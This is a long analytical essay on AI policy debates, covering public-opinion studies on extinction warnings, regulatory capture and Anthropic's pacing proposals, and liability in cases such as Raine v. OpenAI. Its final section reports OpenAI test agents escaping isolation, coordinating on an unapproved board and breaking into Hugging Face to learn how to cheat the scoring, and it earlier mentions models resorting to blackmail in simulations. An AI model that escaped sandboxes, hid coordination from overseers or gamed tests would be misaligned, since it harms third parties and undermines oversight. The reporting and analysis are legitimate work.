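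A more basic problem with ratings is that participants don't have to choose. They can rate both extinction and deepfakes highly, but a legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and asked people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to a real choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings. The ratings also don't rebut El Louadi's argument, because people could keep worrying about the immediate harms that concerned participants most (ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses) and still overlook how much computing power a few companies own.

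### Whom people blame

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the question of blame. The team, based mainly at New York University, tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by writing that a model "thinks", changes readers' opinions. Between January and May 2026 they recruited 900 people in the United States and kept the 815 who passed a reading test.

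Participants read seven or eight pages about either chatbots or recommendation systems, written with or without human-like language. Before and after reading, they considered short stories in which someone was harmed, and ranked the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3). In one story, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong information about allergies, and the customer has a life-threatening reaction.

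Human-like language made almost no difference. When results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of thirteen measures, including all three responsibility rankings, and was inconclusive on the thirteenth. Critics who object to words such as "rogue" may still be right about courts or official investigations, but reading such language in one sitting doesn't seem to change whom ordinary readers blame.

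A separate group read explicit warnings, excerpted from a Center for AI Safety report on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of AI models resorting to blackmail in simulations. Hou and colleagues included this group to check whether a single session could change anyone's opinion. Afterwards, the 97 readers whose answers were included in the analysis had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that safety tests work, but their views on responsibility barely changed.

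| | Average rank before | Average rank after | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1.80 | 1.82 | Favours no shift (4.83) |
| Developer or deployer | 1.96 | 2.01 | Favours no shift (3.27) |
| AI system | 2.24 | 2.17 | Inconclusive (2.21) |

The last column gives Bayes factors. A factor of 4.83 means that the data were nearly five times as likely if the warnings caused no shift as if they caused one, given the researchers' assumptions about how large a shift might be. The researchers treat any factor under 3 as inconclusive.

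The small changes are in the direction critics would predict, with slightly more blame for the machine and slightly less for the people. But a change of 0.07 is what one would see if seven readers in a hundred moved the AI system up one place in every story, and with 97 readers that could be chance. The stories themselves could also explain it, because participants judged a different set after reading, and everyone saw the two sets in the same order. A change in the statements probably also explains why agreement on the questions about losing control of AI fell in all five groups, even among people who had just read the warnings. The earlier statements were mild, such as that AI can influence opinions, while one of the later ones was that humans may be unable to turn it off.

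Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about AI companies. The ranking combined developers and deployers, so it could not show a reader's blame shifting from the company that built the chatbot to the restaurant. The warnings also covered more than extinction. Hinton's worries in the newspaper article included false information flooding the internet, which is a present harm.

Before reading anything, participants blamed users a little more than developers, whereas the expert panel of Saeri and colleagues gave developers more responsibility than users. The stories partly explain this, because several involve a careless user and one involves a malicious user. Still, a company that wanted these participants to blame its customers would not have needed talk of extinction.

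The warnings may have had a subtler effect on language. Before and after reading, participants described a picture of a person chatting with an AI program, and those who had read the warnings used more human-like terms the second time. Hou and colleagues call the evidence strong, although their reported Bayes factor of 2.67 is below their own threshold for that label.

### What a single session can't measure

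Both teams measured opinions shortly after people read a few pages or headlines. Outside an experiment, people see warnings for years, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that effects too small for them to detect could build up or matter across a large population. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied this slower process in *Method, Mind, and Morality* by analysing millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewing 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. The professionals used framings to cope with hard questions, including who is responsible for AI's effects on society. That makes a long-term influence on blame plausible, but the study wasn't an experiment and can't isolate the effect of extinction warnings.

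The other gap concerns institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individual readers, but notes that they do not show what happens to research funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. An editor, a minister or a foundation could neglect those harms even if the public remained worried about them.

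Research money is the hardest of these to assess. Swoboda and colleagues mention that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding, but the analysis they cite dates from 2023, too early to show a lasting change. Continued funding also doesn't rule out distraction, since those organisations might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

### Do editors neglect present harms?

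Extinction takes up a small part of the news about AI's dangers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that described negative effects of AI. About half (50.6 percent) covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9 percent covered legal and rights-related risks, including privacy and discrimination. Only 7.2 percent covered existential risks, and 1.9 percent covered environmental damage. Some articles fell into more than one category.

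These figures are approximate. The researchers had an AI model sort the articles, and about 15 percent of the 1,060 decisions they checked were plainly wrong. They could also get the text of only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls. Neither problem seems large enough that correcting it would make extinction the leading topic.

In a second analysis, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared American outlets by political leaning. When right-leaning outlets wrote about the safety of AI systems, they concentrated on mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about unreliable products. Right-leaning outlets also wrote more about discrimination or toxic content, which appeared in 36 percent of their articles, compared with 25 percent on the left, though the victims were often conservatives.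 We would expect the opposite if extinction crowded out bias. But right-leaning outlets gave less space to economic and environmental harms, 26 percent against 37 percent. Their politics could explain both differences without any competition between topics.

A share calculated over nearly three years of coverage also can't show whether reporting on present harms declined after the extinction statement of May 2023. Even if the share fell, the number of articles on present harms could still have grown. If a newspaper published 100 articles on AI one year, 60 of them about present harms, and 300 the next, with 150 about present harms, the share would fall from 60 to 50 percent, but there would be two and a half times as many articles about present harms.

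Positive coverage of AI may draw more attention away from present harms than talk of extinction does. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies in which Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues found that most research describes coverage of AI as largely positive and focused on economics. Stories about profitable new products also leave less room for stories about the people those products harm.

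### Bills and summits

American policymakers kept working on present harms after the extinction warnings of 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. President Trump later rescinded it, but concern about extinction is unlikely to have drawn his attention away from present harms, since he calls talk of AI's risk to humanity a hoax.

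American states have been more active on AI than Congress. They enacted 144 AI laws in 2025, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, and only two, in California and New York, were safety laws for the most advanced models. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted another 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, along with 28 on data centres. That was slightly behind the previous year's pace, while the Trump administration was trying to limit state AI laws. The privacy association IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) describes a shift from broad AI laws to separate bills on particular harms in areas such as health care, mental health and employment.

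Counting laws overstates the case against distraction. Only 28 of the 144 laws of 2025 placed specific duties on private developers or deployers, and MultiState describes most of those as narrow. The two safety laws make up a much larger share of the laws that bind AI companies than of the total, and MultiState calls them the "headline-grabbing" ones. The totals also leave out failed bills and the hours committees spent on each subject, so hearing schedules and abandoned drafts would be better places to look for distraction.

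The critics' best institutional example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. One of its four round tables on risks covered harms to society, such as bias and threats to elections, while the other three covered misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. Swoboda and colleagues defend this emphasis by comparing it to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of air pollution and habitat loss because international meetings exist to deal with global problems. That is a fair reason to discuss extinction at a summit, but a weaker one for giving present harms so little room, since those harms also cross borders when the same few companies sell their systems in nearly every country that attended.

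The emphasis didn't last. The organisers of two later meetings, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, left "safety" out of the names. A name is only a rough guide to what delegates discuss, but governments moved on to other subjects even though company leaders were still warning about extinction during those years.

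## Would the safety rules that AI companies propose protect them from competitors?

Some AI companies kept asking for safety rules as governments moved on to other subjects, and in 2026 their proposals became detailed enough to examine point by point. The companies warned of catastrophe when they made these requests, but critics suspect they want rules their competitors can't afford to follow.

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, argues that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself, and that governments design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. A subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it, so established firms often prefer a rule that keeps newcomers out. Stigler's best-known example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and hadn't allowed any new major carriers since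 its creation in 1938. Each airline gained a great deal from the restriction, while each passenger lost only a little, so the airlines had far more reason to lobby. The theory doesn't always hold, since Congress ended most airline regulation in 1978 although most of the airlines objected.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how rules that protect businesses from competitors win public support. Baptists wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups never had to meet, and politicians could accept the bootleggers' support while quoting the Baptists. In the AI version, safety campaigners are the Baptists and the companies are the bootleggers, though a chief executive who fears catastrophe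 and owns shares could be both. Yandle's account explains why a law passes but doesn't show whether the law is good for the public.

### Fixed costs and thresholds

Rules can protect large firms because much of the cost of complying is the same whatever a firm's size. *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article by the regulatory adviser Eric Miller, makes this argument about AI. Anthropic can pay people to understand and follow complicated rules, but a ten-person start-up can't.

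The table compares three invented companies, assuming that tests, audits and lawyers cost every AI developer $10 million a year. The last column shows what happens if the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $20 million | 50 percent | 0 |
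| Mid-sized | $600 million | 1.7 percent | 1.7 percent |
| Giant | $20 billion | 0.05 percent | 0.05 percent |

Without the exemption, the start-up probably closes, and the giant gains overall if the start-up's former customers bring it more than $10 million in profit. With the exemption, the start-up has an advantage over both other companies. But relative to revenue, the mid-sized company's burden is still 33 times the giant's. A threshold can therefore protect the smallest firms and still favour the largest firm over its nearest challengers.

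Amodei cited exemptions of this kind when he answered the charge of regulatory capture in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* (Kahn, 2026) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models.

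The two American state laws on the most advanced AI models offer a way to check whether safety rules protect AI companies from competitors. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a different threshold, but after the industry lobbied, the governor and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

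| | California, SB 53 | New York, as first passed | New York, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train the model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on computing to train such models | Annual revenue above $500 million |
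| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Few start-ups come near the computing threshold. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second when running at 40 percent of its top speed. At that rate, reaching the threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Any developer that crosses the threshold, whatever its revenue, has lighter duties under California's rules, such as publishing a report on each new model.

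New York's change from a spending test to a revenue test helped well-funded challengers more than established companies. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A company like that could exceed $100 million in training costs long before it earned $500 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic fall under either test. On this point the state laws do the opposite of what Stigler's theory predicts. The protection for challengers could weaken as chips improve, because 10²⁶ operations will cost less and a fixed computing threshold will reach smaller companies.

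Exemptions for start-ups also do not cover Anthropic's most important competitors, which are OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developers. Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" for a different strategy, in which a firm supports a rule that raises its own costs because it raises its rivals' costs more. Testing for that strategy requires looking at what the company proposes for its equals.

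### What Amodei proposed

In June 2026 Anthropic published a plan for regulation, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It recommends that developers of the most advanced models publish regular risk reports and engage an independent evaluator, which California and New York did not require. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the evaluator could not have financial ties to the company, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. The plan also includes fines for false statements and a power to block risky models.

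Three months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps to slow the improvement of AI models. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* added five principles for legislation. These keep the embedded evaluators and add risk assessments, government-backed tests, a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one, and limits on models whose capabilities exceed what their safeguards can handle.

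| Proposal | Who pays | Who is exempt | Who enforces it | Relief from antitrust law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Leading companies, at least in access and staff time | Companies behind the frontier | Anthropic alone at first, governments if they make it law | No |
| Agreement on standards and speed | Companies, and customers whose products improve more slowly | Companies that don't join | The companies, with government support | Yes, for some limits on speed |
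| Global coordination | Governments, and chip makers that lose sales to export controls | Countries that don't join | Governments | No |
| Risk assessments | Leading companies | Companies behind the frontier | Regulators | No |
| Mandatory tests | Leading companies, in delays and probably fees | Companies behind the frontier | Agencies or testers they license | No |
| Waiting period | Companies with a much more capable new model | Companies behind the frontier | Government | No |
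| Capability limits | Companies whose safeguards lag | Companies behind the frontier | A qualified agency | No |

The last column changes between September and November because American antitrust law forbids certain agreements between competitors. Companies that obey a statute aren't making such an agreement, even if the statute slows all of them down. Replacing a pact with legislation therefore removes most of the legal problem and puts someone other than the companies in charge.

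The November principles are also stricter on enforcement. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could block a company from releasing a model, and also from training it or using it internally. Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that Amodei had considered a cap on the computing power used for research and now prefers limits tied to capabilities. A cap would have directly reduced demand for chips, which might interest investors. It would also have applied equally to careful and careless companies, whereas capability limits favour companies with good safeguards, which Anthropic believes it has.

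The waiting period could preserve the leading company's lead or put it behind a competitor, depending on how the rule is worded. Suppose company A finishes a much better model 60 days before company B finishes one just as good, and the law requires a wait of 90 days. If the wait applies whenever a company greatly improves on its own last model, A can start using its model on day 90 and B on day 150, so A keeps its 60-day lead. If the wait applies only to a model that is better than everyone else's, B can start on day 60, a month before A.

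Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of the second kind. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the wait lasts 14 days and applies to models that advance the frontier, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. The company also put off training its next model from November to January at the earliest. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to delay itself first, so these steps are some evidence that Amodei means what he says. However, they are less demanding than what he wants the law to require, and he describes them as experiments. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent that morning, so investors apparently didn't expect the plan to harm the company much. They may have expected weaker rivals or a safer business.

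Global coordination is the proposal that most clearly benefits American companies. Amodei wants to combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports, a block on Chinese access to foreign data centres, and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of someone else's. These three measures would weaken the Chinese developers whose cheaper models compete with Anthropic's. The safety reason for them is that a slowdown in democratic countries achieves less if developers elsewhere carry on. A cartel faces the same problem, since it loses customers to producers outside the agreement unless it deals with them. Anthropic would benefit whether Amodei was motivated by safety or by competition, so the benefit doesn't establish his motive.

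### The request for antitrust relief

The proposed agreement on speed attracted the most suspicion. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support, and he asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), Altman said two days later that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or for legislation, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

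On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in federal court in California, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint relies almost entirely on executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and describes the pact as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew of the legal risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to. The National Society of Professional Engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978.

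Officials in the Trump administration were hostile to AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and antitrust exemptions together, though he stressed that this was his personal opinion (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies approached Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption", well beyond the narrow waiver Amodei described in public. On the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

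Antitrust specialists are less worried about joint safety work, and few think AI companies need an exemption from antitrust law to do it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them about an exemption and quotes their answers anonymously. Nearly all rejected one from Congress, and the most common answer was that guidance from the antitrust agencies would be enough. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. One respondent warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

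These answers distinguish two kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably share test methods or reports of dangerous behaviour under existing law. An agreement to release better products more slowly is much harder to defend, and it is also the kind that could help them commercially. Each company spends enormous sums because it fears falling behind the others, and a mutual slowdown would reduce that pressure. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) similarly argues that slowing down may be sincere and still give the leading companies useful time to deal with imbalances created by rapid progress. Congress could get the same delay without a private agreement by writing the waiting period into law and having an agency enforce it.

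### Three critics who want different things

Matt Stoller, who campaigns against monopolies, objects to who writes the rules. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) ties the warnings to the share sales, as other critics do. He also doubts that the companies have a sustainable business, since they compete fiercely with one another and with cheaper Chinese models. Companies in that position would have a strong motive to limit competition. But Stoller infers the motive from their finances, and he first published the essay on September 11, the day before Amodei's proposals appeared. Those proposals partly address his objection, because Amodei wants legislators to make the rules and agencies to enforce them, but the outline still came from the chief executive of a regulated company.

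Without disputing Amodei's sincerity, Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which can revise them when they get in its way. In particular, Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that his company already carries out. This is the argument that regulation can raise rivals' costs, and exempting start-ups doesn't answer it.

Karpf's most detailed objection is to the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government can punish them if they refuse. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that they wouldn't be independent if funders with a stake in Anthropic paid them as much as its engineers, and that if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He thinks the arrangement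 would resemble Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

Anthropic answered some of this in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. METR has previously said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing. That addresses the concern that Anthropic pays its evaluators' salaries, but not the concern that evaluators may be drawn to a better-paid job there. The November principles would supply the government enforcement that Karpf found missing, but only if Congress passes them.

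Some of the proposals also appear not to benefit Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two passages in which Amodei turns down protections that a regulated industry usually wants. He says that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that a company that follows the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. OpenAI's leaders published an essay the same day calling for shared limits on AI capabilities. Parekh notes that they named no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Karpf's warning about self-regulation fits their essay better than it fits Amodei's.

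David Sacks thinks strict rules would mean too much government and, in his version of the capture charge, would eliminate start-ups and freely downloadable models. He calls the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicts that models would wait for approval while China went ahead. Amodei replied that whether regulation leads to capture depends on what the rules contain, and that he wants to leave room for downloadable models. A test before release could still be harder on those models, because a cautious agency might refuse to approve a model that its developer can't recall once thousands of people have copied it.

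Karpf considers government enforcement essential, but Sacks calls it capture. Kahn disagrees with Sacks, pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, which big chains probably find easier to follow. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training an advanced AI model, and diners don't all choose among the same five restaurants. The cigarette industry is a closer comparison because it has a few large producers and, since 2009, an agency that must approve new products.

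### Philip Morris and the law its rivals opposed

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, Philip Morris and other tobacco companies fought it in court. In 2000, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. Philip Morris, which sold about half of American cigarettes, then began to support a law that would grant it.

Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied Philip Morris's internal documents to understand why the company sought government regulation of tobacco (*Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, 2005). They found that the company worried its bad reputation was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. Executives hoped regulation would make the company look responsible and improve its position in lawsuits. Keeping competitors out was not the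 main theme of the documents. If the same is true of AI companies, critics who look only for attempts to keep out start-ups could miss what the companies hope to gain.

The alliance behind the bill fits Yandle's description closely. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the leading anti-smoking group, negotiated the text with Philip Morris, and large medical charities supported the result. Reynolds American and Lorillard, the next largest cigarette makers, opposed it. Opponents called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's main brand. They argued that limits on advertising would make it hard for any other brand to win over Marlboro's customers, and that the approval process would stop them from competing with new products.

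President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009. Cigarettes already on the market in February 2007 could stay there without review. A company with a newer product had to show that it was "substantially equivalent" to an older one or submit a full application, and it needed the FDA's permission to advertise a product as less harmful. The barrier was the application rather than the FDA's fees, which rise with a company's market share and so don't weigh more heavily on small firms. In August 2009, Reynolds, Lorillard and others sued to overturn the marketing restrictions, but Philip Morris didn't join them.

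The annual reports of Altria, Philip Morris USA's parent company, give approximate shares of American cigarette sales.

| | 2009 | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris USA, all brands | 50 percent | 51 percent | 47 percent |
| Marlboro | 42 percent | 44 percent | 42 percent |

Market shares hardly moved for years after the law, which fits the rivals' prediction. But Marlboro's share had been growing faster before the law, from about 38 percent in 2003, so the law didn't speed up its rise. Nobody knows what would have happened without the law. The number of cigarettes Philip Morris sold fell by about half between 2009 and 2023, so keeping a steady share still meant selling far fewer cigarettes. Its rivals also became more concentrated when Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015.

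The effect on new products was much stronger. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that the FDA had received nearly 3,800 submissions for new tobacco products by January of that year and had decided none of them. Most of those products were already on sale and could stay there during review, but companies couldn't sell newer ones until the FDA cleared them. In June 2013 the agency cleared its first two products under the equivalence process, both Newport cigarettes made by Lorillard, one of the companies that had fought the law.

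Philip Morris gained little from the barrier when smokers began to switch to e-cigarettes. The FDA didn't extend its rules to e-cigarettes until 2016, and it then postponed the deadline for applications. In the meantime a newcomer, Juul, took most of the market. Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris, paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of Juul in 2018 and lost nearly all of it. The first e-cigarette the FDA authorised, in 2021, was Vuse, made by its rival Reynolds.

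Small companies did badly. Small and large companies sought approval for millions of vaping products, and by July 2025 the agency had authorised 39, from four companies. One of the four, NJOY, was independent when it won approval, and Altria bought it the next year for about $2.75 billion. Meanwhile, unauthorised disposable e-cigarettes, mostly from China, spread through American shops. Altria, which has a commercial interest in complaining about them, estimates that illegal products make up more than half of the market.

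Amodei's proposals would avoid one fault of the tobacco law by exempting companies behind the frontier, and they have no equivalent of the clause that spared older cigarettes from review. Delays are harder to avoid, because an agency with the power to block models could take months over each decision. A company with several products already on sale can survive that more easily than a challenger whose first advanced model is waiting for approval. Developers abroad could meanwhile bypass review and release models for anyone to download, as the makers of disposable e-cigarettes bypassed it to sell their products, while American competitors still had to follow the rules.

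## Who escapes blame when harm is put down to users or to "rogue" AI?

Once somebody has been hurt, courts decide who pays, and each side's description of the harm becomes part of its case. A company can argue that a customer misused its product, as OpenAI has in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. It can also argue that an AI agent acted in a way nobody intended. Critics accuse OpenAI of encouraging that argument after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

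### How courts divide responsibility

American courts decide most AI injury cases under negligence and product liability law, the details of which vary by state. In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that monitoring a risky AI test costs $2 million and removes a 5 percent chance of $100 million in damage. The expected loss is $5 million, so a company that skips the monitoring is negligent. Courts use the probability a careful company would have estimated beforehand, so these cases often depend on what the defendant could foresee.

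Under product liability, a company can owe damages for a defective design even if it was careful. A customer's misuse is often only a partial defence, because manufacturers have to allow for misuse they can foresee. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that carmakers must design for crashes, even though crashing isn't a car's intended use. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was too extraordinary for the maker to have reasonably foreseen and should count as the sole cause of the harm. Otherwise the jury divides the fault. If the damages are $10 million and the injured user was 30 percent to blame, the user can recover $7 million.

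Many AI cases also involve a deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use, such as a hospital or a bank.

| | Common ground for liability | Common defence |
|---|---|---|
| User | Harming someone deliberately or carelessly | The product was defective |
| Deployer | Choosing an unsuitable system or failing to supervise it | The developer hid the flaw |
| Developer | Unsafe design, poor testing or missing warnings | The user's misuse was unforeseeable, or the deployer altered the system |

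American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over another teenager's suicide proceed against Character.AI, which makes role-playing chatbots. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question. European law is clearer, since a directive that takes effect on December 9, 2026 treats software as a product.

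### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. In their complaint, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. The family alleges that it eventually helped him plan his death. They say that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT brought up the subject 1,275 times.

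The family accuses OpenAI of designing for emotional dependence because it was profitable. The law firm Tyson & Mendes notes that the complaint cites the rise in OpenAI's valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion after it released the model Adam used. That is weak evidence of motive, since investors had many other reasons to raise the valuation. The allegation about monitoring matters more, because if OpenAI's own software detected the danger, the company will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

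In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argued that if anything about the product did contribute, the fault lay in his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (quoted in Futurism). OpenAI's terms forbid users to seek advice about self-harm and tell them not to rely on the chatbot as their only source of facts, TechSpot reports. The company also cited a clause limiting its liability and wrote that Adam had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used ChatGPT (Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*).

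In PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, calls OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit "disturbing" and accuses the company of blaming everyone else. OpenAI says that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the court needs the full context.

The list of misuses makes a bad impression, but defence lawyers usually plead every available defence because a defendant can lose one it leaves out. The causation argument is serious, because if Adam was already at high risk, a jury has to decide whether ChatGPT made the difference. The claim that his use was unforeseeable is much weaker, since OpenAI had written a rule against that use. The rule may also carry less weight against a 16-year-old, because California lets minors cancel most contracts.

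No judge or jury had tested either side's account when OpenAI filed its answer. Since then, many more plaintiffs have made similar claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes five new private lawsuits and the coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general announced against OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Two days later, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. These are still allegations, but their number weakens the misuse defence, because a company can less plausibly call a customer's behaviour extraordinary when many other customers have done the same thing.

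### Three accounts of the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face case had no outside user to blame. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, and had turned down their safeguards to measure their full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions, shared what they learned on an unapproved message board, and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

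METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. OpenAI later established that the check they were trying to defeat was missing from its version of the test, so the attack gained them nothing.

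OpenAI's first account of the incident, its statement of July 21 (OpenAI, 2026), centred on the models, describing them as so "hyperfocused" on the test that they went to "extreme lengths" to pass it. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that such language shields the company, since people had chosen to turn the safeguards off. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that crediting the models with an autonomy they don't have is a "convenient framing" because it excuses OpenAI and makes its products look unstoppable.

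Khlaaf is right about the convenience, but the evidence contradicts her on autonomy, at least in the practical sense of acting without instructions. According to KQED, the models were told to hack, but not to break into another company. METR's records show agents dividing up work that no employee had assigned, and OpenAI published messages in which a few agents called the attack wrong and refused to take part. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom also calls it misleading to deny that the agents went rogue. They were still pursuing the test score OpenAI had set them, but the machines in classic thought experiments about dangerous AI also do damage while pursuing the goals they were given.

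Autonomy doesn't settle who is responsible, though. A dog chooses whom to bite, and in California its owner still pays.

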